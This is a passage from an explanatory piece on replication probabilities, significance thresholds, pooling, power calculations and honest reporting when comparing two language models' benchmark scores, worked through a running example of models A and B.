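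In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compare these problems with the replication crisis in psychology. Researchers in both fields can make choices about data after seeing results, such as which examples to filter out, and can omit details others need to check a claim. Machine learning papers also often don't specify which population their data represent. If nobody has defined the larger set of questions a benchmark is drawn from, it is hard to say what would count as a fair repeat of the experiment.

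### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have collected the original p-values of many machine learning comparisons, rerun the comparisons on new data and counted how many were significant again. Berrar's simulations don't qualify because they used synthetic data. Psychology and economics do have such studies, which Vu and Faridani used to check their forecasts.

A small part of Patel's study comes closest to repeating a machine learning comparison. Patel identified eleven design decisions that appeared to matter in one London borough and tested them again in a second. Four held up and seven did not, including four whose effects changed sign. The seven included all four effects smaller than about 4 points, which is roughly the variation between training seeds. One larger effect, with a p-value of 0.016, went from −6.9 points to +2.3. These results are consistent with low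 replication rates, but eleven decisions in one application are too few to estimate a rate. The boroughs may also differ, in which case some reversals would not mean the first result was wrong.

We can't estimate a failure rate from the existing reruns either, because researchers choose which comparisons to rerun and which results to publish. Those who suspect that a field's progress is exaggerated tend to retest claims that look doubtful, which would make the failure rate look too high. Those who retrain their own method are more likely to publish if its lead survives, which would make the rate look too low.

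A proper study would be feasible. Researchers could take every comparison with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 from a set of papers that share their models and question-level results, then test the same models on new questions from the same sources. About 50 borderline results would be enough to distinguish a replication rate of 30% from one of 50% with 80% power. Finding enough papers that report the necessary data would be harder, since none of the 171 results that Zeng and colleagues collected included an estimate of variance.

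## What a low replication probability says about the evidence

If such a study found that only 30% of borderline leads were significant a second time, many readers would conclude that most of the leads were false or that the original evidence was poor. Statisticians have argued over that inference since Goodman's 1992 article. The dispute matters to a team with A's 2.2-point lead, because a replication probability of one half or less seems like a reason to doubt that A is better than B.

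### Goodman's claim and Senn's reply

Goodman argued that researchers treat p = 0.05 as fairly strong evidence against the null hypothesis, even though an identical experiment would miss significance about half the time. Senn denied that this shows the evidence is overstated. Senn later noted that Goodman had called this reply a misreading of the article.

Senn argues that an inference is about the true difference, whereas a replication probability also depends on the next sample. With A's split of 70 to 48, the predictive estimate is 0.20 for a repeat with 250 questions, 0.52 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 10,000. The evidence about A and B is the same in all three cases. To use the replication probability to measure evidence, we would have to assume that we will repeat the experiment exactly once, at the same size, and that the first experiment matters only because it predicts the second. Senn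 calls it absurd for inferences to depend on these assumptions.

Goodman's objection to p-values, that a repeated experiment has only an even chance of giving a result at least as strong, also applies to Bayesian probabilities. In 1908 the statistician known as Student analysed a small trial of two sleeping drugs and gave odds of about 666 to 1 that one was better. These odds correspond to a one-sided p-value of 0.0014, read as the probability that the favoured drug is actually worse. If someone repeated the trial at the same size and analysed the new data alone, they would have only an even chance of getting odds at least that high. If this discredits the p-value, it discredits Student's odds as well.

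The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo republished Senn's letter with approval in December 2025, in *Modest replication probabilities of p-values*. Mayo objects that replication probabilities are not part of Fisher's testing methods or Neyman and Pearson's, so we shouldn't fault those methods for giving low ones. In the comments, Llewelyn defended replication as a concept that clinicians and scientists already understand. Mayo replied that they would do better to learn the concepts the tests are based on.

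Mayo is right that nobody designed the p-value to predict the next experiment, but surveys of the replication fallacy found that many researchers use it that way. A replication probability is a direct way to correct this mistake. Senn's argument does not correct a reader who thinks p = 0.04 guarantees that the next run will be significant.

### Evidence from many runs

Senn also points out that the replication probability can be modest even when the evidence is overwhelming. If half of a long series of trials were significant in the same direction, nobody would doubt the effect. Senn gives a numerical example in the comments below Mayo's *Excerpts from S. Senn's Letter on "Replication, p-values and Evidence"* (2012). If half of 100 trials are significant, their z-scores vary around about 2. The average of these z-scores has a standard error of 0.1, so the z-score for the whole series is about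 20.

A low replication probability is compatible with a real lead that each run is too small to detect reliably. Suppose that A's true lead over B is only 0.7 points. A would then win significantly in about 9% of runs, and most teams that tried to confirm a significant win would fail. But over 100 runs the combined z-score would be about 6.4, which is strong evidence that A is better.

A team with one significant result doesn't have such a series, though. As Senn says, a single z-score of 2 does not mean that half of the later trials will be significant. The long series shows only that a replication probability of one half is not a defect in the p-value.

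### Why a result should not guarantee its own repetition

Senn goes further and calls the modest replication probability desirable. If a low p-value made another low p-value almost certain, we would know before running the second experiment that the two together would give stronger evidence than the first alone. A predicted result would then count as nearly as much evidence as an actual one. Senn compares this to a defence lawyer who has one alibi witness and claims to effectively have two, because a second could have been found.

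A consistent forecaster can't expect, on average, to become more confident in a particular conclusion. Senn gives the example of someone who says on Monday that rain on Wednesday is quite probable, but that by Tuesday they will be certain of it. Anyone who knew on Monday that they would be certain on Tuesday would already be certain.

We can check this for models A and B with the uniform prior. After the first run, the probability that B is actually better is 2.1%. If the team adds another 1,000 questions and pools the results, the pooled p-value has about an 80% chance of being lower than 0.043. In those cases, the probability that B is better falls to an average of less than 0.5%. In the other 20%, it rises to an average of about 9%, so the overall average is still 2.1%. The team can reasonably hope that the extra questions will strengthen the evidence, but it can't count that evidence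 before running the test.

Senn adds that anyone who expects the next p-value to be smaller than the current one must have prior reasons to think the current one understates the evidence. Conversely, in a field where the replication probability at p = 0.05 is well below one half, prior knowledge suggests that the p-value overstates the evidence. In medical trials, an effect with p = 0.05 had the wrong sign 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% under the uniform prior. This is a better argument for Goodman's conclusion than a replication probability of one half, because it relies on how large true effects are.

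### How confident we can be that A is ahead

Senn's confidence about the direction of an effect also depends on the uniform prior, which Senn describes as rarely appropriate. Under the assumptions of the shrinkage formula, the chance that A is truly ahead depends on the same factor s:

chance that A is truly ahead = Φ(z × √s)

The table applies this to A's lead and compares the result with the replication probability under the same assumption. The row for medical trials uses the mixture of four distributions that van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues published.

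| Assumption about true margins | Chance that A is truly ahead | Estimated true lead | Replication probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.98 | 2.2 points | 0.52 |
| Spread of 3 points | 0.97 | 1.9 points | 0.45 |
| Like medical trials | 0.93 | 1.4 points | 0.31 |
| Spread of 0.5 points | 0.80 | 0.4 points | 0.07 |

In the last row, which might describe small changes to one system, a repeat would almost certainly fail, yet A is still four times as likely to be ahead as behind. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* distinguishes the probability of a correct sign from the probability of replication. Someone who has to pick one of the two models should pick A in every row, but the last row gives little support for a claim that A's method is a useful improvement.

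These calculations spread the prior probability smoothly over all margins. The strongest claims that p-values overstate the evidence rely instead on a prior that puts a lump of probability on a margin of exactly zero. *p values overstate the evidence against the null legit or fallacious* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog, advises asking anyone who makes the claim what they mean by it. It suggests that one honest answer is that their calculation starts with such a lump.

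Senn illustrates the effect of the lump with an optimist and a pessimist. Both think there is a 50% chance that a treatment works, and they agree on how large the benefit would be if it does. If it doesn't, the pessimist thinks it could be harmful, while the optimist thinks it would do nothing. A marginally positive trial can leave the pessimist 95% sure that the treatment works and the optimist 95% sure that it is useless. The optimist reasons that a small observed benefit is more likely to come from a useless treatment than from one with a large benefit.

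That example requires both of them to expect enormous benefits, typically more than 100 standard errors, if the treatment works. With more ordinary expectations, the disagreement is smaller. Suppose true margins between models have a spread of 3 points. The pessimist, who thinks A may be worse than B, ends up 97% sure that A is better. The optimist, who thinks A is either better than B or exactly equal to it, ends up 80% sure. Their replication probabilities, 0.45 and 0.38, differ by only 0.07 even though one has 3% doubt and the other 20%, so the replication probability is a poor guide to how much doubt remains.

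Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that p = 0.05 corresponds to odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of a real effect, not the 19 to 1 that a reader might wrongly infer. If a real effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand, about a quarter of such results would be false positives. A researcher would have to be 87% sure of the effect before running the experiment to reduce the false positive risk to 5%.

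Defenders of the p-value reply that the discrepancy comes from the prior probability concentrated on zero. *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014) reports that Casella and Berger argued in 1987 that this concentration biases the prior towards the null hypothesis as much as possible. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, adds that significance tests control error rates and were never meant to compare the odds of two hypotheses. Machete also notes that the Bayesian answer agrees with the test when the prior is diffuse.

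Whether it is reasonable to put a lump of prior probability on a true margin of zero depends on what the experiment compares. The true margin between two models from different laboratories is almost certainly not exactly zero. But if A is B with a reworded prompt, a margin of practically zero is quite likely, and Colquhoun's odds are a better guide than Senn's 95%.

### Pooling the two runs

Suppose the team tests both models on 1,000 new questions. Only A is right on 66 of them and only B is right on 52, so A leads by 1.4 points, with a z-score of 1.29 and p = 0.20. The replication has failed by the significance rule.

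Over both runs, A alone was right on 136 questions and B alone on 100:

pooled z = (136 − 100) / √236 = 2.34

The pooled p-value is 0.019, which is stronger evidence than the first run's 0.043. The estimated lead has fallen from 2.2 to 1.8 points, but the standard error has fallen from 1.09 to 0.77, so the 95% confidence interval now runs from 0.3 to 3.3 points instead of 0.1 to 4.3. The failed replication has therefore made the team more confident that A is better.

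When two runs are the same size, we can also get the pooled z-score by adding their z-scores and dividing by √2. The second run therefore strengthens the evidence if its z-score is more than 0.41 times the first. A would need to lead by more than about 0.9 points in the repeat, and a 0.9-point lead alone would have a p-value of about 0.40. A smaller lead, or a lead for B, would weaken the evidence.

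A pooled analysis does not ensure that each study provides sufficient evidence by itself. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* explains that this is the purpose of the two-trials rule in drug development, which requires each of two studies to be significant. If A had led by 4.4 points in the first run and not at all in the second, the pooled p-value would still be about 0.004, but most people would want to know why the second run showed no lead.

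Pooling also carries over any bias in the first run. Suppose that A has no true lead and the team chose it from many variants because it led by 2.2 points. The pooled result would show a significant lead for A about 23% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the repeat alone. A team that chose A because of its first result should judge the repeat by itself.

The pooled p-value is also valid only if the team didn't use the first result to decide whether to run more questions. If a team stops after a significant first run, and otherwise adds a second run of the same size and tests the total, its false-alarm rate is about 8% instead of 5%.

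### Significant in one run and not in the other

To show that the two runs conflict, the team has to test the difference between them, not just note that only one found a significant lead. A's lead was 22 questions in the first run and 14 in the second. The difference of 8 has a standard error of √(118 + 118), or about 15, which gives a z-score of 0.52 and a p-value of 0.60. The runs agree about as well as two repeats of one experiment usually do. For A's result to be significantly worse in the second run than in the first, B would have had to lead by about 0.8 points.

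Gelman and Stern (2006) warned in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* that even large changes in p-values can reflect small changes in what was measured. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares a result with p = 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, to one with p = 0.005, which would impress them. The z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81, a gap of only 1.1 standard errors of the difference between two runs, so two runs of one experiment could easily produce both results.

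The same mistake can occur when one paper tests two benchmarks. If a new method beats the baseline with p = 0.043 on mathematics questions and p = 0.20 on coding questions, a researcher might write that it helps with mathematics but not with coding. But if the leads are 2.2 and 1.4 points with equal standard errors, as in the two runs above, there is no good evidence that the method helps more with mathematics than with coding.

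Goodman and Senn seem to agree that researchers shouldn't overreact when studies appear inconsistent, and Senn thinks Goodman's calculation is a useful warning against doing so. Thirty years after Goodman's article, van Zwet and Goodman wrote that it is wrong to interpret a nonsignificant repeat as contradicting the original, and they recommended combining the evidence. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* makes the same argument and warns against combining only the significant results, because their effect estimates tend to be too large. A team that reported only its first run would claim a lead of 2.2 points, when the two runs combined give 1.8.

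### What a success or a failure shows

Vu and Faridani used their estimated distributions of true effects to calculate how much a repeat should change our minds. They call an effect "near null" if a repeat of the same size has less than a 5% chance of finding it significant. Such an effect is within 0.315 standard errors of zero, or about 0.34 points for models A and B. The limit in points shrinks as the sample grows, and would be about 0.11 points on 10,000 questions.

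In experimental economics, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near null. That chance falls to 2% after a successful repeat of the same size, but rises only to 21% after a failed one.

A successful repeat changes the probability that a finding is near null more than a failed repeat does. Suppose there are 100 economics findings with p = 0.05, of which about 16 are near null and the other 84 have larger true effects. The replication probability is 0.25, so about 25 repeats succeed. Near-null effects succeed only about 3% of the time, so they account for about half a success, or 2% of the 25. The other 75 repeats fail. These include nearly all of the near-null findings, but also about 60 findings with larger effects, because the experiments were too small to detect most of those effects reliably. Near-null findings therefore make up only 21% of the failures.

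A success is about nine times as likely for a larger effect as for a near-null one, whereas a failure is only about 1.4 times as likely for a near-null effect as for a larger one. Failure is weaker evidence than success because the experiments have low power. If experiments on larger effects succeeded 90% of the time, a failure would be strong evidence that the effect was near null.

In psychology, the chance that the effect behind a finding with p = 0.05 is close to zero falls to 4% after a successful replication and rises to 33% after a failed one. In the social science experiments, that chance is 76% before any replication, 21% after a success and 82% after a failure.

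The comparison between fields also bears on the dispute between Goodman and Senn. A finding at p = 0.05 has a low replication probability in both economics (0.25) and social science (0.10). In economics, this is mainly because modest effects are hard to detect, as most of the effects behind the findings are not close to zero. In social science, it is low because most of the effects are close to zero. A low replication probability alone therefore doesn't show whether a lead is small but real or doesn't exist.

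These probabilities use only whether the repeat succeeded or failed, but a team that has run the repeat also knows the size and direction of the lead. A's 1.4-point lead with p = 0.20 counts as a failure, but it is about 1.75 times as likely if A's true lead is 2.2 points as it is if there is no true lead. If B had led by 1.4 points, the repeat would also have failed with p = 0.20, but that result is about 100 times as likely with no true lead as with a true lead of 2.2 points for A. Pooling the two experiments would give a p-value of 0.019 if A led the repeat and 0.60 if B did.

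## Choosing a threshold, sizing the next run and reporting the margin

The team with model A's 2.2-point lead still has to decide whether to claim it, how large to make a second run, and how to describe the result. Statisticians disagree most about the first decision, because they don't agree on whether 0.05 is a sensible threshold or whether to use a threshold at all.

### The case for 0.005

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Researchers would still publish results between 0.005 and 0.05 but would call them "suggestive". Goodman was among the 72 signatories.

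One of their arguments uses the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if there is a real effect than if there is none. Under what they consider reasonable assumptions about the size of the effect, p = 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4, and p = 0.005 to one between 14 and 26.

Their other argument is about false positives. Suppose a field tests 1,100 ideas and 100 of them work, roughly the ratio Benjamin and colleagues cite for psychology. At a threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 useless ideas come out significant. Even if the tests detect all 100 good ideas, a third of the significant results are false. At 0.005, only about 5 useless ideas come out significant, which is about 5% of the significant results if the tests still detect all 100 good ones.

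Those shares assume perfect tests. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, if the good ideas have a true lead of 2.2 points, a test at 0.05 detects about 53 of them, and 49% of the significant results are false. Testing at 0.005 lowers that share to 19% but detects only 22 of the good ideas, missing more than three quarters of the real improvements.

Machete objects that Benjamin and colleagues never quantified this loss. They did say that collecting about 70% more data would avoid it. To keep 80% power for a 2.2-point lead, the team would need about 3,200 questions instead of 1,900.

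### Justifying a threshold, or dropping it

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) argue in *Justify your alpha* that no single threshold suits every study. They want researchers to choose one before collecting data and to defend the choice by weighing the harm of a false claim against the harm of a missed effect. They also want researchers to stop using the label "statistically significant".

Lakens and colleagues think the evidence for a 0.005 threshold is weak. Benjamin and colleagues, who proposed it, cited a large psychology project in which 23 of 47 results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 results between 0.005 and 0.05. But the difference between those two rates has a p-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Lakens and colleagues add that some p-values just under 0.05 come from researchers who tried several analyses until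 one worked, which would lower that group's replication rate for a different reason.

They also worry that larger original studies would leave less money for repeats. This objection is weak for a multiple-choice benchmark, where extra questions cost little, but stronger for agent tasks that take hours each or methods that require retraining a large model.

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, propose dropping thresholds entirely. They want editors to treat the p-value as one piece of evidence alongside the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, earlier results, and costs and benefits. They would accept a paper with a p-value of 0.2 if the question mattered and its authors interpreted the result accurately.

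They also point out an inconsistency in the 0.005 proposal, which applies only to new effects. Suppose one study finds p = 0.003 and a repeat finds p = 0.03. The repeat counts as a success because it only has to reach 0.05. In the opposite order, the original would have been suggestive and the repeat would not have counted as a replication, although the evidence is identical.

The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends significance tests. It describes thresholds as helpful when someone has to act, provided the threshold reflects the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. In practice, this is close to what Lakens and colleagues recommend.

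Vu and Faridani found that a replication probability of 0.8 requires p-values of 0.0001 or less. On 1,000 questions, A would need a lead of about 4.2 points. They don't recommend such a strict cutoff because it might discard informative evidence, put fields that can't collect large samples at a disadvantage, and encourage researchers to search harder for an analysis that passes. Berrar's threshold of 0.003 does not apply to a single benchmark with many questions.

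### Using 0.05 as a screen

A threshold of 0.05 is easier to defend for deciding what to test again than for deciding what to believe. In the laboratory with 1,000 comparisons, 200 models have a true lead of 3 points and 800 have a true lead of half a point. About 158 of the large improvements and 53 of the small ones pass at 0.05, compared with 96 and 8 at 0.005.

Suppose the laboratory retests the 211 models that passed at 0.05, using 1,000 new questions for each and the same threshold. About 125 large improvements and 4 small ones pass both tests. The second round adds only 21% more questions, and the two tests together keep more of the large improvements and fewer of the small ones than a single test at 0.005 would.

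McShane and colleagues object even to this use, because they say a p-value has no general connection to the gain from pursuing an idea. They would choose ideas using a model of how large effects usually are. If every comparison uses the same benchmark, both approaches rank the ideas in the same order. But their objection is right when benchmarks differ in size. If true margins have a spread of 0.5 points, a result with p = 0.05 gives an estimated true lead of 0.2 points on 200 questions but 0.5 points on 10,000, so the idea tested on 10,000 questions is the better one to pursue.

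A company choosing between two finished models, A and B, doesn't need a significance threshold. If they cost the same to run, A is still the better bet. A researcher who wants to announce a better training method needs much more evidence, and successfully repeating the experiment is a better standard than any single p-value.

### How many questions to run

The number of questions needed for a given power is:

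questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the per-question difference / margin²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power, because 80% of the area under a standard normal curve lies below 0.84. For 95% power, 1.645 replaces 0.84. The difference on each question is 1, 0 or −1, so its variance is approximately the share of questions on which the models differ, here 0.118. For a lead of 0.022 (2.2 points), the formula gives about 1,900 questions for 80% power and 3,150 for 95%. If the true lead is only 1.1 points, 80% power takes about 7,600 questions, because halving the lead quadruples the number needed.

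Kotawala checked this formula on three pairs of real models by repeatedly drawing the recommended number of questions. The tests were significant 80% to 83% of the time.

Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut. Many power calculators assume that the two models answer different questions, and give the number of questions per model. A researcher might then multiply that number by 1 minus the correlation between the models' answers to allow for pairing. With G\*Power, R's pwr package and a standard textbook formula, this gives about half the correct number. For A and B, it would suggest about 950 questions instead of 1,900.

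### Why planning on the observed margin misses the target

A team that runs 1,900 new questions because A led by 2.2 points will, on average, have less than an 80% chance of success. The true lead may be smaller or larger than 2.2 points, and overestimating it lowers the power more than underestimating it by the same amount raises it. The power rises from 80% to 99% if the true lead is 3.3 points, but drops to 29% if it is 1.1 points. Vu and Faridani cite a proof that this kind of planning falls short of its target even when the original estimates are unbiased and nobody has selected the results.

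Micheloud and Held (2021), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, therefore recommend averaging the power over the plausible true effects. They also suggest shrinking the original estimate first, because published effects tend to be too large. The shrinkage formula extends to a repeat of any size, with r again standing for the repeat's standard error divided by the original's:

chance of success = Φ((s·z − 1.96r)/√(s + r²))

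The table shows A's chance of a significant win in a repeat, using the same assumptions about true margins as before.

| Assumption | 1,000 questions | 1,900 | 3,150 | 7,600 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead is exactly 2.2 points | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Uniform prior | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Spread of 3 points | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
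| Like medical trials | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Spread of 0.5 points | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Using the shrunken lead instead of the observed one in the ordinary formula helps, but the resulting run is still too small. With a spread of 3 points, the shrunken lead is 1.9 points and the formula gives about 2,400 questions, for an average chance of success of 68%. To reach 80%, the team needs about 4,650 questions, or about 18,000 if benchmark margins resemble results from medical trials.

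In the last row, where A is a small modification of B, even 30,000 questions give only about a 50% chance, because the true lead is probably too small to detect or doesn't exist. The team would do better to spend the money on a larger change.

Besides power, *Sample Size Justification* (2023) lists the desired accuracy of the estimate and the limits of the researcher's resources as legitimate bases for choosing a sample size. Planning for accuracy requires no guess about the true lead. For a 95% confidence interval that extends 1 point either side of the estimate, the team needs about 4,500 questions. Vu and Faridani advise using the largest feasible sample or, when a practical decision depends on the result, weighing the cost of more data against the cost of a mistake.

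### What current benchmarks can resolve

Kotawala used the sample-size formula to check whether public leaderboards are large enough for the gaps they display. A gap counts as resolved if the benchmark has at least as many questions as the formula requires for 80% power, taking the displayed gap as the true one. This is the same as requiring a z-score of at least 2.80, which corresponds to p = 0.005, so a resolved gap would also meet Benjamin and colleagues' threshold.

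Kotawala compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gave 40 pairs. Eleven were unresolved.

| Gap between the models | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| Over 5 points | 23 | 0 |

The same check produced the earlier MMLU-Pro count of four unresolved gaps out of nine, despite the benchmark's 12,032 questions. A Bonferroni correction left that count unchanged but raised the total for the four smaller benchmarks from 11 to 14.

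Kotawala stresses that calling a gap unresolved neither implies that the two models are equal nor overturns a significant p-value. A's lead, for example, is significant but unresolved, because the benchmark has only about half of the 1,900 questions needed to resolve a 2.2-point gap. The check also treats the displayed gap as the true gap, so it is too lenient when selection has inflated the lead.

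Benchmark designers can run the calculation in the other direction. If models typically differ on 11.8% of questions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3.0-point gap with 80% power, and about 12,000 to detect a 0.9-point gap. Xu and colleagues give a similar rule for the inflation of the top score. When the leading models are about equally good, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Cutting the estimated inflation on SWE-bench Verified from 0.9 to 0.3 points would therefore take nine times as many tasks, or 4,500.

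### Questions, training runs or datasets

More questions can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose again that the true margin varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and that the team wants to show that A's training method is better. For 80% power at a true lead of 2.2 points, the standard error must be at most 0.79 points, which requires more than 1,000 questions and more than one training run per method.

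| Training runs per method | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4,100 |
| 5 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 2,300 |

Going from two runs to three reduces the number of questions needed by about 6,000, while going from five to ten reduces it by only 500. The best combination depends on what a training run costs relative to a question. The table assumes that the team already knows how much the margin varies between runs. If the team has to estimate this from the same few runs, it needs more runs, because the t-test then has a higher critical value.

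Testing a claim about performance on many kinds of task requires more kinds of task. On MMLU-Pro, the fourth-ranked model leads the fifth by 6.6 points. Kotawala's formula gives 432 questions as enough to resolve this gap if the questions are independent. But a few subjects account for much of the lead, so if a repeat would use other subjects, the requirement rises to 13,621 questions, which is more than the benchmark has. Adding questions on the same 14 subjects would barely help, but adding two subjects of the usual size would be enough.

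Teams can't add problems to some benchmarks, such as AIME. They can include problems from another competition, but then the claim is about competition mathematics in general rather than AIME, and the report should say so.

### Adding data until the result is significant

A team that adds a second 1,000 questions only when the first 1,000 fall short of significance has a false-alarm rate of about 8%. If the team keeps testing the running total after every 1,000 questions, the rate rises to 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty.

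The Social Science Replication Project, which repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, collected data in two stages and stopped after the first if the result was significant. Micheloud and Held note that its plan did not mention adjusting the threshold for the second look.

The simplest valid approach is to fix the size of the repeat in advance, use only new questions, and judge the repeat by itself. A team that wants to pool its data can instead decide beforehand when to test the combined data and use a stricter threshold for each test. The Pocock boundary, a common correction from clinical trials, requires p < 0.029 at each of two equally spaced tests. A's first result (p = 0.043) would have missed this threshold, but the pooled result after the failed repeat described earlier, in which A led by 1.4 points, would have met it (p = 0.019). The team can't adopt this plan after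 seeing the first result.

Stopping a repeat early because it looks unlikely to succeed does not increase false alarms. Suppose the team plans 4,000 new questions and pauses after 1,000 with the models tied. By Micheloud and Held's formulas, the chance that the full repeat will be significant is 89% if the true lead is assumed to be the original 2.2 points, 37% if the calculation combines the original result with the new data and allows for the uncertainty in both, and 13% if it ignores the original result. They argue for calculations that allow for uncertainty, because assuming the original lead is correct would justify continuing almost any failing repeat.

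Leaderboards that update continuously need a test that stays valid however often the results are checked. In such a test, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it on A each time only one model gets a question right. With a stake of 20%, the capital is multiplied by 1.2 when A is right and by 0.8 when B is. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has the same false-alarm rate in A's favour.

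With A's 70 wins and 48 losses, one unit grows to 7.8. After the failed repeat, with 136 wins and 100 losses in total, the capital is 12 units, still well below 40. If the true lead is 2.2 points, this gambler needs about 1,800 questions on average to reach 40. But the 20% stake suits a lead of that size, and if the true lead is 1.1 points, the capital slowly shrinks even though A is better. Practical versions spread the money over many stakes, which protects against a bad choice of stake but slows the growth.

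Being able to stop at any time therefore requires more data. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that continuous monitoring required 2.15 times as many questions. It also left one more pair of neighbours unresolved, with a gap of 1.9 points and an ordinary p-value of 0.00006. A team that needs a single answer should fix its sample size, while a public leaderboard that someone checks every day should use continuous monitoring and collect the extra data.

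### Whether the margin matters

Significance depends on the size of the benchmark as well as the size of the lead. Suppose a company will switch to a new model only if it is at least 1 point better. On 100,000 questions, a 0.25-point lead has a p-value of 0.02 and a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.46 points. The lead is probably real, but even the top of the interval is well below the 1 point this company needs.

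By contrast, suppose that on 200 questions a model is right on 16 that the other model gets wrong, and wrong on 8 that the other gets right. It leads by 4 points, with p = 0.10. The interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so the true lead could be zero or very large. If true margins have a spread of 3 points, the estimated true lead is 2.4 points and the model has a 90% chance of being truly ahead. The company should be much more interested in this non-significant result than in the significant one, and should test the model on more questions.

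The interval for A's lead, 0.1 to 4.3 points, includes leads that would justify switching and leads that would not. Testing whether A is more than 1 point better gives a z-score of 1.10 and p = 0.27. If the true lead is 2.2 points, the team needs about 6,400 questions for 80% power to show that it exceeds 1 point. Gao and colleagues use a minimum margin in their leaderboard. The organizers set it in advance, and a pair of models remains "unresolved" until the data show that one beats the other by more than that margin. Their method tests models repeatedly on a fixed set of questions, so it can't show whether a lead would hold on new ones.

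### What to report

A reader should be able to work out from the report which repeat the p-value refers to and how far the claim extends. For a comparison like A against B, the report should include:

- the margin, its confidence interval, the exact p-value, and the number of questions that each model alone got right, so that readers can redo the test;
- what varied in the experiment (questions, answers, training runs, datasets) and what stayed fixed. The American Statistical Association asks authors to describe the sources of variation their figures cover and, where possible, those they don't;
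- how many variants, prompts or checkpoints the team tried, and whether it chose the winner on the same questions;
- how the team chose the sample size, and whether it looked at the results before it finished collecting data;
- the smallest margin that would matter in practice, ideally fixed before the experiment;
- a range for the replication probability, with the assumption behind each end.

A fair range for A's lead is from 0.07, if A is a small modification of B, to 0.45, if the two models were developed separately. Teams with records of their own past comparisons can narrow the range. Leaderboard operators should also report the uncertainty in each rank. Xu and colleagues estimated that each of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified could plausibly have finished anywhere from first to sixth.

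Suppose the team writes in its abstract: "Our training method significantly improves accuracy (p < 0.05)." The sentence leaves out the size of the lead, and many readers will take "significantly" to mean "by a lot". It also makes a claim about the method when the team has trained only one model with it. Before a repeat, an honest version would be:

> Model A scored 2.2 points higher than model B on 1,000 questions (95% interval 0.1 to 4.3, p = 0.043). We trained each model once and compared no other variants. The result suggests that A is better than B, but we have not tested whether the training method is responsible. A repeat of the same size would probably not be significant.

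The last clause is safe under every assumption in the range above. Now suppose the team tests both models on 1,000 new questions, having planned in advance to run the second set whatever the first showed, and A leads by 1.4 points:

> Model A led model B by 2.2 points on the first 1,000 questions and by 1.4 points on 1,000 new ones (95% interval −0.7 to 3.5, p = 0.20). The second lead is not significant on its own, but the two runs are consistent. Together they give an estimated lead of 1.8 points (0.3 to 3.3). We trained each model once.

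It would be just as misleading to write that the result "failed to replicate" and leave it there as to report only the first run. If the repeat succeeds, with A alone right on 72 of the new questions and B alone on 46, the team can make a stronger claim:

> Model A led model B by 2.2 points on the first 1,000 questions and by 2.6 points on 1,000 new ones (95% interval 0.5 to 4.7, p = 0.017). The combined estimate is 2.4 points (0.9 to 3.9). A is very likely better than B on questions of this kind. We trained each model once, so the lead may not carry over to new training runs.

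A team that picked A from several variants because of its first score should leave the combined estimate out of both versions.
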